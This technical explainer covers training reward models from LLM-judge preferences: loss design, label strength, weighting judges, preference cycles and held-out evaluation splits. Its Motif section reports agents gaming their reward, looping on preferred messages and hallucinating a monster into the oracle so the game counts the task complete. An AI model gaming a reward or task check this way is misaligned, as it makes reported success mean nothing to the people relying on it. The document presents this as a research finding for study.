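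Early stopping ends training before the scores have spread too far. Developers usually decide when to stop by checking pairs kept out of training. The average loss on these pairs is very sensitive to inflated scores, since a pair in the wrong order has a loss of about 8 if the gap is 8, but only 1.3 if the gap is 1. Agreement, the share of pairs in the right order, doesn't change if every gap doubles. A developer who picks the stopping point by agreement alone can therefore end up with a good ranking but badly exaggerated gaps. If the judge prefers the higher-scored trajectory in only 70% of the unseen pairs with a gap near 1.4, where the model predicts about 80%, dividing all scores by about 1.65 corrects those predictions without changing the ranking.

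### Ties and strength in the loss

With q = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together. Discarding ties would lose this information. But a label of 0.5 treats a judge that always answers "tie" the same as one that picks each side half the time. Extended versions of the Bradley–Terry model distinguish these cases by giving ties their own probability, with an extra parameter for how readily the judge declares one.

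A strength label can be used as a soft label, meaning a target probability that the preferred response wins. This changes the best gap between the two responses' scores. If "slightly better" is set to 0.65 and "much better" to 0.9, the best gaps are 0.62 and 2.20. With 0.7 and 0.95, they are 0.85 and 2.94.

Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight changes how much the pair counts relative to other pairs, but not the score gap that minimizes its own loss. A weight of 3, for example, is like including the pair three times. Weights are therefore suited to recording how much evidence a label rests on. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) weights each pair's loss by its number of comparisons. By this rule, a label of 0.8 from ten verdicts counts ten times as much as the same label from one answer's probabilities.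 That is too much if the judge nearly always repeats its first answer, because the repeats add little evidence.

### The model that reads the trajectory

Different kinds of models can produce the score, provided that the same model, with the same weights, scores both trajectories in a pair. A linear model on named features takes the least computation and is the easiest to inspect, but it misses anything those features don't measure. Alternatively, a pretrained language model can turn each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the developer trains only a small network on top. The developer computes each embedding once and can then train many reward models with little extra computation. Sun and colleagues used this method to complete more than 12,000 training runs. However, a single embedding of an agent's long record may not capture the one false sentence that decided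 the verdict.

The most capable and most expensive option is to train a whole language model with a scalar output. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3.5-9B to score websites built by coding agents. The preference labels come from users of Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, who asked two unnamed models for the same website, tried both results and voted. The reward model's accuracy therefore measures its agreement with people rather than with an LLM judge.

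The reward model takes as input the user's request, the website's code and an interaction trace, which records another agent using the finished site for up to 30 steps. Chi and colleagues trained it for one pass over 20,160 pairs, using the hard-label loss and no weight decay. Every 20 updates, they measured agreement on separate validation pairs and kept the version with the highest agreement. On 6,858 newer pairs, adding the traces to the code raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.2%, though the paper elsewhere reports 70.8% for the best reward model. The best prompted judge reached 69.1%.

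A separate experiment on games suggests that the gain came from the video. Adding only the other agent's actions and reasoning to the code left accuracy at about 68.6%, while adding only the video raised it to 70.2%. Model size made a modest difference. With code and full traces, models with 4 and 9 billion parameters both reached 70.2%, and one with 27 billion reached 71.4%.

The reward model's performance also depended on how its input was made. Chi and colleagues trained one model on recordings of an agent that responded to what it saw. That model reached 70.1% on similar recordings but only 67.3% on recordings of random clicking. A developer who changes the format or content of trajectories after training could see a similar drop.

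They then trained a website builder using a reward model that takes only the traces as input. The reward model's training pairs contained no failed websites, so they gave failures fixed rewards, from −5 for submitting nothing to −3.5 for a page that doesn't display. Such constants make sense only relative to the range of the model's scores. Training with the trace-only reward model instead of a code-only one cut the share of failed builds from 18.7% to 11.5% and the amount of code by 35.7%.

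### Motif

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of the whole procedure to an agent, with an LLM as the judge. The agent plays NetHack, a difficult game about exploring a dungeon, collecting items and fighting monsters. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message, such as "The door opens." The judge, Llama 2 70B, compared pairs of these messages rather than whole trajectories, so the reward model scores single moments and the agent collects rewards throughout a game.

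Klissarov and colleagues recorded games by agents at many stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs of observations from them. They prompted the judge to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse the messages from both observations, and choose one or neither. The prompt also listed killing monsters, collecting gold and descending stairs as examples of good play. If a program found no verdict in the answer, they asked the judge once more, and they dropped the pair after a second failure.

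The loss is the usual one plus a term for ties, −log √(P(first wins) × P(second wins)), which is the same as setting q to 0.5. In 5% to 10% of pairs, the two messages were identical and the program recorded a tie without asking the judge. These automatic ties contributed nothing to the reward model's training, because identical messages always get the same score, so their gradient is zero.

The reward model is a small convolutional network that reads a message character by character. Klissarov and colleagues trained it on 80% of the pairs for ten epochs (passes through the data), by which time the loss on the other 20% had levelled off. They then turned its scores into rewards in several steps:

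1. Subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Set every score below the median to zero, to reduce noise from the judge's mistakes.
3. Divide each remaining score by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current game.

The second appearance of a message thus earns an eighth of the first reward, and the third a twenty-seventh. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops of seeking out armour and weapons that the judge preferred, even though they had no action for using them. The cut at the median also removes differences among low scores. The reward model gives some of its lowest scores to messages about kicking the player's own kitten, but after the cut these earn zero, the same as a dull message in the lower half.

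Agents trained only on these rewards scored higher in the game than agents trained on the game score, and combining the two rewards raised the score further. They also killed their pet in 33% of games, compared with 99% for agents trained on the score. The hints in the prompt explain part of the success, but rewards from a prompt without them also worked well.

In one task, a plausible reward led to a strange result. The agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. They then stayed peacefully near another monster until it looked like the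 oracle, and the game counted the task as complete.

Agents trained on the task's reward alone didn't discover this trick. With a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing, agents learned to go down and find the real oracle. The trick depended on combining the two rewards, so checking how well the reward model fitted the judge's labels wouldn't have revealed it.

### When the fit recovers the right order

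Fitting a separate score to each of N trajectories requires on the order of N log N random comparisons. Reward models are usually trained on far fewer, often one comparison for every two trajectories. Sun and colleagues prove that training can still succeed, because the model computes each score from the text, so what it learns from one comparison also applies to similar texts.

Their main theorem assumes that the true score is a smooth function of a text's embedding, that few comparisons have a near-certain outcome, and that training gets close to the best fit for a network of suitable size. Under these assumptions, as the number of comparisons n grows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the predicted score gaps approach the true ones over most of the embedding space.

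The guaranteed rate is very slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks like n^(−(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d)), where d is now the number of embedding dimensions, β measures smoothness and α measures how rare near-certain outcomes are. With β = 2, α = 1 and 1,000 dimensions, halving this factor would take 2^251 times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but it doesn't explain why 20,000 pairs are often enough. Real texts probably vary in far fewer ways than their embeddings allow.

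The bound on the error in a gap also has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p is the preference probability. The bound is therefore more than ten times larger at p = 0.98 than at p = 0.5, which is another reason to include close pairs.

However, a developer needs only the right order to pick the best of several attempts. Sun and colleagues prove a separate lower bound on the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly, assuming that the labeller makes fewer mistakes as the true gap grows. If the model agrees with the labels on at least a share 1 − δε of pairs, and the labeller is almost always right on all but a share κ, then the model puts at least a share 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of pairs in their true order. For an LLM judge, the "true" order is the one that the judge's underlying preferences imply, including its biases.

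This worst-case guarantee is weak in practice. Even with 99% agreement and the most favourable split between δ and ε, it covers only 60% of pairs, less κ. Below about 94% agreement, it covers none. Reward models usually do much better, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

If only the order matters, there are alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose labelling each answer separately as "won" or "lost", training an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and using the classifier's log-odds of winning as the score. This works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees. But it ignores which answer each one was compared with, so a mediocre answer that beat a terrible one counts as a winner.

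They compared the two methods on answers from six language models, using existing reward models to simulate the labeller. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model then scored the pick. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

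These experiments may overstate how well either method would work with an LLM judge. The simulated errors are random and concentrated on close pairs, whereas a judge's biases are systematic, and both methods would learn them. The experiments also found that comparing answers to different prompts gave better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar. This benefit may also be overstated, because the simulated labeller already had a score for every answer to every prompt, and a pairwise LLM judge has no such scores.

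### Hard and soft labels

A hard label can be a single verdict or a rounded probability. If a judge prefers A 80% of the time, single verdicts on many such pairs average about 0.8, so the fitted score gap is right apart from some noise. Rounding turns every 0.8 into a 1. In the worked fit, it would turn 8, 7 and 9 wins out of ten into three certain wins. The order A, B, C would stay the same, but the scores would no longer be finite, and the labels would no longer show that B and C are closer than A and B.

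Rounding can still help if the judge's probabilities are unreliable. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared hard and soft item-wise fits with eight small open-weight judges, on news summaries that people had scored for four qualities. They averaged the judges' probabilities over both display orders before fitting. The table gives the rank correlation between the fitted scores and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

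| Judge | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.98 | 50.40 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 45.48 | 43.56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.22 | 44.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.03 | 45.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.61 | 42.40 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 36.11 | 33.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.15 | 34.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.00 | 15.70 |
| All eight together | 47.34 | 49.40 |

If a judge's probabilities fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, soft and hard labels would give the same order. Multiplying the log-odds by a constant above one makes every probability more extreme but only multiplies the gaps between scores by that constant, and rounding is the limit as the constant grows. Real judges give probabilities that conflict with one another, so a soft fit has to reconcile preference strengths that may mean little. Hard labels worked better for six of the eight judges. Pooling the judges averaged out much of the noise,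 and soft labels then worked better. This suggests using soft labels for a panel and testing both for a single small judge, although none of these fits had to generalise to new texts, as a reward model does.

### Weighting judges by reliability

The pooled soft fit, at 49.40, was less accurate than Gemma alone, at 50.40, so adding seven weaker judges on equal terms did some harm. A natural remedy is to give each judge k a multiplier γ_k and to fit it together with the scores:

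P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(γ_k × (r(A) − r(B)))

At a true gap of 1, a judge with a multiplier of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, and one with a multiplier of 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time. If a developer ignores this difference and averages the two judges' probabilities, a true gap of 1 becomes a fitted gap of 1.11, and a true gap of 3 becomes 2.28. More labels don't remove this distortion. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals from a pooled fit contained the true scores less often as comparisons were added, because the intervals shrank around wrong values.

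The multipliers introduce another arbitrary scale, since halving all of them and doubling all the scores leaves the predictions unchanged. Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the logarithms of the multipliers to sum to zero. With only one judge, the multiplier can't be separated from the scale of the scores.

Qian and colleagues use the same idea, but divide the gap by a judge-specific number instead of multiplying by one. This raised the correlation for the eight judges from 49.40 to 50.50, barely above Gemma alone. But the method needed no human labels, and without them a developer wouldn't have known to choose Gemma.

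The weights mostly measure how consistent each judge is. Across the eight judges, they had a correlation of 0.90 with a measure of how rarely a judge contradicts itself, and 0.72 with the judge's accuracy against people. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, if most of the panel consistently prefers longer answers, longer answers may still get higher fitted scores.

A reliability weight also can't represent a judge that is right about something the others miss. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two complete pieces of code. A is correct but terse, and B is polished but contains a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A with probability 0.62, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it with probability 0.15. All three judges respond equally strongly to the qualities they agree on, so they get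 equal weights. The pooled probability of preferring A is 0.31, so B wins, and more comparisons only make that result look more certain.

Yu and colleagues added a term to the model for each judge's systematic departures from the consensus. They compared the full model with pooling and with Xu and colleagues' reliability weights on held-out verdicts. On three public datasets, reliability weights improved accuracy over pooling by at most one percentage point, while the full model improved it by six to nine. On a fourth, the full model gained only one point. Much of the improvement presumably comes from predicting a different preference for each judge, which a reward model with a single score per trajectory can't do. A developer who trains such a reward model on a panel's labels still has to decide whose preference it should follow when the judges disagree.

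## Judge preferences that no single score can reproduce

Some disagreements between a reward model and its judge would remain even with unlimited labels from a judge that always gave the same verdict on the same pair. They arise when no set of scores, one per trajectory, fits the verdicts, or when the verdicts depend on information that isn't in the reward model's input.

### Cycles

In a cycle, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores that match the first two verdicts put A above B and B above C, so they also put A above C and get the third verdict wrong. The same happens with any other two of the verdicts, so no set of scores can match all three.

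The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't match even two of the judge's three preferences. At the best fit, each trajectory's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. Each trajectory here has one win and one loss, so all three get the same score. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.69 per pair, no better than chance.

If the verdicts differ in strength, the fit produces a ranking, but not always the one that matches the most verdicts. Suppose the soft labels are 0.65 for A over B, 0.95 for B over C and 0.55 for C over A. B then has 1.30 wins, A has 1.10 and C has 0.60, and their fitted scores are 0.99, 0.71 and 0 respectively. This ranking matches the strong verdict for B over C but reverses the other two, whereas the order A, B, C would match two. Training minimises the loss, and reversing a nearly even verdict adds little to it.

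Researchers usually report cycles as a share of triples and agreement as a share of pairs. In a group of n trajectories, each pair belongs to n − 2 triples, so reversing one verdict removes at most n − 2 cycles. If a share r of triples are cycles, then every ranking gets at least r/3 of the verdicts wrong. Quicksort, which splits the group around one trajectory at a time, makes at most one mistake per cycle, so some ranking gets no more than r(n − 2)/3 of the verdicts wrong. With eight trajectories and a cycle rate of 4%, the best ranking gets between 1.3% and 8% of verdicts wrong.

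### How often judges produce cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge answers to AlpacaEval instructions. They compared answers from three language models at a time, showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% throughout, close to the 25% expected from random choices.

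Later measurements cover other judges and other texts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) uses long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses eight summaries of each of 30 documents.

| Judge | Material | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
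| Llama 4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Summaries, judged on coherence | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Summaries, judged on coherence | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Summaries, judged on coherence | 2.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Summaries, judged on coherence | 4.1% |

The averages for summaries are low, but some groups are very inconsistent. Between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. On one document, 30.4% of Mistral Small's triples were cycles, more than coin flips would produce on average. Gupta and Kumar found that cycles concentrate where the summaries differ only subtly. Several attempts by one agent at one task are likely to be just as similar, and a reward model most often has to rank groups of this kind.

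Position bias causes some of the cycles. Xu and colleagues found far more of them on instructions where at least one verdict changed with the display order. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles where the order made no difference. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of inconsistent verdicts, and so did allowing ties.

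Other cycles arise by chance. A judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, drawing each verdict at random with the model's probabilities, would still produce cycles among trajectories with close scores. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, argue that real judges behave differently. They found a roughly constant cycle rate as the number of cases grew in three small open-weight judges, which ranked households for housing and patients for emergency care. This isn't evidence against the model, because they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from a fixed pool, and a random subset has the same expected cycle rate as the whole pool for any judge, including a Bradley–Terry one. The rate falls towards zero in their simulated Bradley–Terry judge, but there the cases are evenly spaced in score.

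A better test is to simulate verdicts from the fitted scores and check whether the real judge produces more cycles than the simulation. Counting them is easy, because the formula that Pokharel and colleagues use needs only the number of wins, s, for each trajectory:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Eight attempts with 7, 6, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0 wins form 56 triples, of which 55 are transitive. The remaining triple is a cycle among the three attempts with four wins each.

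### Rubric rules that one score can and can't fit

A judge that follows its rubric perfectly can still produce cycles if the rubric implies them. The rule "if both succeed, prefer the shorter" doesn't imply cycles, although it seems to need both records. For records of under 1,000 steps, it can be reproduced by a score of 0 for each failed attempt and 1,000 minus the number of steps for each successful one. A single score can also reproduce the ordered rubric for the web shop if each step grades a record by itself. The grades then work like the digits of a number, with the first step's grade as the leading digit.

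Adding a tolerance can break this. Suppose the rule is "prefer the shorter record, but if the lengths differ by fewer than ten steps, prefer the one that ran more tests", and three attempts look like this:

| Attempt | Steps | Tests run |
|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 1 |
| E | 108 | 2 |
| F | 116 | 3 |

E beats D and F beats E, because in each pair the lengths are close and the longer record ran more tests. But D beats F, because it is 16 steps shorter. No single score can reproduce this cycle. Fixed length bands, such as 100 to 109 steps and 110 to 119, would remove it, because a record's band doesn't depend on the record it is compared with. However, 109 and 110 steps would then count as different lengths.

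If a judge's tolerance for small differences leads only to ties, a single score can still reproduce its preferences. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts it as an inconsistency when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C. But scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce this pattern if any gap below 0.5 counts as a tie.

Another common rule with the same defect is "prefer the record that wins on more criteria". If one criterion ranks three records A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two criteria to one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this kind of majority vote to language models' results on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, using metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. It searched every set of three metrics out of six and found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. With that many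 sets to search, one cycle wasn't hard to find, and the count doesn't give the share of comparisons affected. Adding up each record's points on the criteria, instead of counting wins, avoids these cycles.

A panel of judges that votes on each pair can produce the same cycle even if every member is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles from a single model. The model may have several orderings, each consistent, and its repeated answers mix them.

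### What the judge sees and the reward model doesn't

The judge reads two trajectories together and may notice a flaw in one only by contrast with the other. In the web shop, customers with no orders need a minimum of one page, and only attempt B's patch kept that minimum. Seeing it in B may lead the judge to check why it is there and find the fault in A. The judge may well miss that fault when it compares A with C, which changed nothing.

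The reward model has to give A the same score in both comparisons. Training produces a compromise that depends on how often each kind of comparison appears in the labels. A capable reward model might learn to detect the missing minimum from A alone and give A a lower score. It would then disagree with the judge on the pairs where the judge missed the fault, even though the reward model was right.

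Comparing two answers directly can also mislead a judge. Tripathi and colleagues found that a more assertive style swayed the pairwise judges they tested. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, reduced such biases by having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, suggest that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Verdicts that depended on display order fell by 16.1% and departures from a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%, so most of the inconsistency remained.

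They also compared the judge's pairwise verdicts with the scores it gave each answer alone. GPT-5-Chat's verdicts agreed with its scores on 77.7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, but on only 41.5% when one model wrote them all. A rate below half suggests that many close answers got identical scores.

The judge may also have information that the reward model lacks, such as a reference solution, hidden test results or tools for running the code. Suppose a hidden test decides the verdict on 20% of pairs, and nothing in the trajectories predicts its result. The reward model can only guess on those pairs, so its agreement can't exceed 90%, even with more labels. Asking the judge again wouldn't reveal the cause, because the judge would repeat the same verdict.

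The developer can give the reward model the same information, if it will be available when the model is in use. Withholding that information from the judge would also raise agreement, but by making the labels worse.

Giving a reward model the judge's room to reason is harder, because a standard reward model returns its score without writing anything first. Feng and colleagues told judges to give a verdict with no explanation. On close answers, this made Qwen3-30B 52% less stable, while a few of the strongest judges stayed as stable or improved. The experiment measured the judges' consistency, not a reward model's agreement with them, but it suggests that some judges' verdicts depend on intermediate steps that a reward model would have to carry out internally.

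### Scores from different tasks

Only gaps between scores matter, so if each label compares two responses to the same task, adding a constant to all of one task's scores changes neither the loss nor the same-task agreement. The labels therefore don't determine this constant, or offset, for each task. Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee for score gaps, but it covers gaps between tasks only if some comparisons connect the tasks. A real network's offsets aren't arbitrary, since all tasks share its weights. They might depend on the length of the request or the programming language, for example, and nothing in the labels would correct this.

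Best-of-n isn't affected, because it compares attempts at one task. Training that subtracts the average score of each group of attempts isn't affected either. A fixed threshold is much riskier. If a developer releases only work that scores above 1, and good database migrations score around 0.5, the threshold blocks them. It may also let through poor bug fixes, if bug fixes have a higher offset.

Average scores on a dashboard can mislead in the same way. Suppose bug fixes average 2 and migrations average −1. If the share of bug fixes rises from 50% to 70%, the overall average rises from 0.5 to 1.1 even though the quality of the work hasn't changed. Running the old and new agents on the same tasks and comparing their averages removes the offsets.

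To set a threshold, the developer can subtract the score of a reference attempt from the scores of other attempts at the same task. A positive result then means "better than the reference", so the threshold is only as demanding as the reference. Centring each task's scores on zero has a similar limit, because an average attempt scores zero whether the task is easy or most attempts at it fail. To compare quality across tasks, the developer needs cross-task comparisons or absolute labels, such as whether each attempt passed its tests.

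### Models without a single score

A pairwise model that reads both trajectories can represent cycles and use contrast, but it needs a separate run for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a cheaper alternative called a general preference model. It reads one answer at a time and returns a short list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score. In the smallest version, answer i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

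s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s(i, j), so the model has no position bias. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the vectors all have length 1, s(i, j) is the sine of the angle from i to j. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next with probability 0.70. A multiplier computed from the prompt can make these preferences stronger, and longer vectors can represent more complicated patterns.

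Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial cycles, which they made by choosing each pair's winner by a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Bradley–Terry models matched 50.0% to 62.9% of the preferences, below the two-thirds limit, while the general model matched all of them. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the general model with the best of four vector sizes raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% at two billion parameters and from 90.6% to 91.9% at eight billion.

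These gains mostly disappeared on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of model on it, along with a hybrid that adds an ordinary score gap to the general model's output. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the better of two vector sizes.

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
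| General preference model | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid | 57.63 | 70.95 |

When the general model gives each answer two numbers, no answer can beat all three members of a cycle. A winner would need all three to lie less than 180 degrees ahead of it, but they are spread around the whole circle. Using more numbers per answer helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number, some cycle still rules out an overall winner. The hybrid solves this because an answer with a high enough ordinary score can beat every member of the cycle. Even so, the hybrid's advantage over Bradley–Terry is less than two points, and neither benchmark tests agreement with a judge on agent trajectories.

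When Zhang and colleagues used the general model to train language models, it did worse than its accuracy would suggest. After three rounds with the two-billion-parameter version, the trained model won 45.6% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo, while one trained with a Bradley–Terry model won 42.1%. But the first model's answers were longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was 36.1%, compared with 40.0% for the second. By the third round, training with the general model gave a lower corrected win rate in all four of their set-ups.

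Computing the preferences takes little more computation than a single score, since eight attempts need eight runs and some quick arithmetic. The greater drawback is that the output is a table of preferences, not a ranking. To choose a winner, the developer has to add a rule, such as taking the attempt with the most wins, and the result then depends on which other attempts are in the group. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have one win. Adding a second copy of C gives B another win and makes it the winner, although A still beats B. To show a score on a dashboard, the developer also has to choose a reference to compare attempts with.

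Another option is to skip the reward model and rank each group of attempts with the judge itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way on travel planning in *ArenaRL*. Each attempt in a group of N receives a reward of 1 − rank/(N − 1), where the best attempt has rank 0. With eight attempts, comparing every pair gave a win rate of 32.9% against reference plans. A knockout tournament, seeded by comparing each attempt with one fixed attempt, reached 32.5% with half as many comparisons. *ArenaFlow* (2026) adopts this tournament.

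A knockout always produces a winner, even when the judge's preferences form a cycle. With three attempts in a cycle, the winner is whichever one sits out the first match.

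## Measuring agreement on pairs kept out of training

A large reward model can match almost all the verdicts in its training data by memorising them, so developers measure agreement on pairs they kept out of training. Held-out agreement is the share of these pairs on which the reward model and the judge prefer the same trajectory.

### What counts as a match

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the usual definition. For N test pairs in which the judge picked a winner,

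agreement = (pairs where the winner scores higher + ½ × pairs with equal scores) / N

Half credit for a tie matches the average score of a coin flip, and leaving it out can distort the result. Kirin (2026) found this problem in an earlier version of the work reported in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. Kirin trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activations to predict which of two chat replies a person preferred. The program cut conversations off at 384 tokens, which in 8.1% of test pairs removed the final replies, the only text that differed. The two inputs in each of these pairs were then identical and got identical scores, and the program counted every such tie as an error. Giving these pairs half credit raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. A developer who shortens trajectories should therefore count how many pairs become identical.

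Nearly equal scores cause a smaller problem. When Kirin ran another model twice with the same settings, the higher-scoring response changed in 311 of 8,552 pairs, probably because of rounding, and accuracy moved by about half a point. Scoring the test set twice measures this noise, and the developer can treat scores that differ by less than the noise as equal. But dropping all pairs with a small gap raises agreement by removing the hardest comparisons.

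The definition doesn't cover pairs that the judge calls a tie. Suppose the judge declares 100 ties in 1,000 pairs, and the reward model matches 720 of the other 900 verdicts. Agreement is 80% if the developer leaves out the ties, 77% if each tie gets half credit, and 72% if ties count as errors. Leaving them out is the most common choice. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026), for example, removes pairs whose two responses have equal ratings. Half credit adds no information, since every reward model gets credit for 50 matches from the 100 ties.

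A developer who wants to know when two attempts are equally good needs a three-way measure, in which the reward model can prefer either attempt or predict a tie. The model predicts a tie when the gap between the two rewards is below a threshold, and a predicted tie counts as a match only if the judge also declared one. The developer has to choose the threshold on validation pairs that are separate from the training and test pairs. The measured agreement is hard to interpret without the number of ties, whichever tie rule is used.

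Models that read both replies at once also need to be tested with each pair in both orders. Kirin's first version reported 95.2% accuracy for such a model, but the test always showed the preferred reply first. In a rerun, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% in the reverse order. Averaging the model's outputs over the two orders gave 64.7% accuracy. Ordinary reward models don't need this check because they score each reply separately.

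### What to keep out of training

The simplest split assigns pairs to training or testing at random, but this leaks a lot of information from training into the test set when each task has several attempts. Ten attempts at one task form 45 pairs, and a random 80/20 split puts about 36 of them in training and 9 in the test set. Each attempt belongs to nine pairs, so both attempts in a test pair almost certainly also appear in training pairs.

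The training verdicts also imply many of the test verdicts. If a consistent judge prefers A to B and B to C in training, it will prefer A to C in the test. For a judge that ranks all ten attempts consistently, the 36 training verdicts imply about 70% of the test verdicts. Most of the rest are between neighbours in the ranking. An item-wise fit, which uses none of the text, could match all of the implied verdicts.

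Biologists have had the same problem when predicting which drugs bind to which proteins. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) tested baselines that knew only how often each drug or protein had appeared in a positive pair. When the data were split at random, these baselines matched advanced models. Their performance fell to near chance on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative pairs for each drug and protein. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer this balancing to keeping whole items out of training, which they consider too restrictive when data are scarce. That objection is weaker for agents, because a developer can usually run more attempts.

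Labelling each pair in both orders creates a second leak if one row goes into the training set and the other into the held-out set. One of Kirin's early classifiers had this fault. Its data included each pair twice, once with the sign reversed, and the program split the rows at random. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to about 61% once the program kept both rows of each pair in the same set.

The remedy is to choose a larger unit and keep it whole:

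| Unit kept whole | What is new in the test | Claim that good agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Only the combination | The model can fill in missing comparisons between judged trajectories |
| Trajectory | The attempts | It can rank new attempts at known tasks |
| Task | The tasks and the attempts | It can rank attempts at new tasks of the same kind |
| Agent model | The agent's habits and style | It can rank the work of an agent it hasn't learned from |
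| Time | Whatever changed after the cut-off | It would have worked in the following period |

Any of these splits can be right, depending on the task. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) makes this point about an archive of 128 datasets for classifying time series. Recognising a hand movement in new people requires a split that keeps each person's recordings together, while recognising a known person requires new recordings of that person. It reports that the split doesn't suit the task in 24 datasets, and that another 17 have exact copies of training examples in the test set. In one dataset, these copies make up 37% of the test set. Agents often produce identical patches for an easy bug, so the developer should also check the held-out pairs for copies of training examples.

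Splitting by trajectory leaves many pairs in neither the training set nor the test set. If seven of the ten attempts go to training and three to the test, 21 pairs remain for training and 3 for testing, and the other 21 have one trajectory on each side. The developer has to drop those pairs or report them separately. In research on protein interactions, Park and Marcotte separated test pairs by whether training contained both proteins, one or neither. They found much higher scores when it contained both, according to *SPRINT*, which describes a later program for the same problem. Pairs with both proteins in training made up almost all of earlier test sets but only 19.2% of a large database.

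Splitting by task wastes no pairs, because both responses in a pair come from the same task. It is the best default for a reward model that will score new work, but the task has to be defined broadly enough. If the test set contains another bug from the web shop's order history, the reward model may already have been trained on that code, so keeping whole repositories together would be safer.

A split by agent model should also hold out tasks. Otherwise, the test shows only that the reward model can score a new agent on familiar tasks. Testing on pairs newer than the training pairs comes closest to actual use, and Chi and colleagues tested their website reward model this way. But tasks, agents and users may all change at once, so a drop in agreement alone doesn't show which change caused it.

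Le and colleagues measured how much agreement can fall when the data change. They trained small reward models on one preference dataset, used them to write soft labels, and trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on those labels. They then tested the larger models on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. With the original labels, a model tested on a different dataset scored 5.22 points lower than a model trained on that dataset. Replacing the original labels with soft labels lowered the score by another 1.15 points. Most of the loss came from the change of dataset, though the prompts, response style and labelling rules all changed together.

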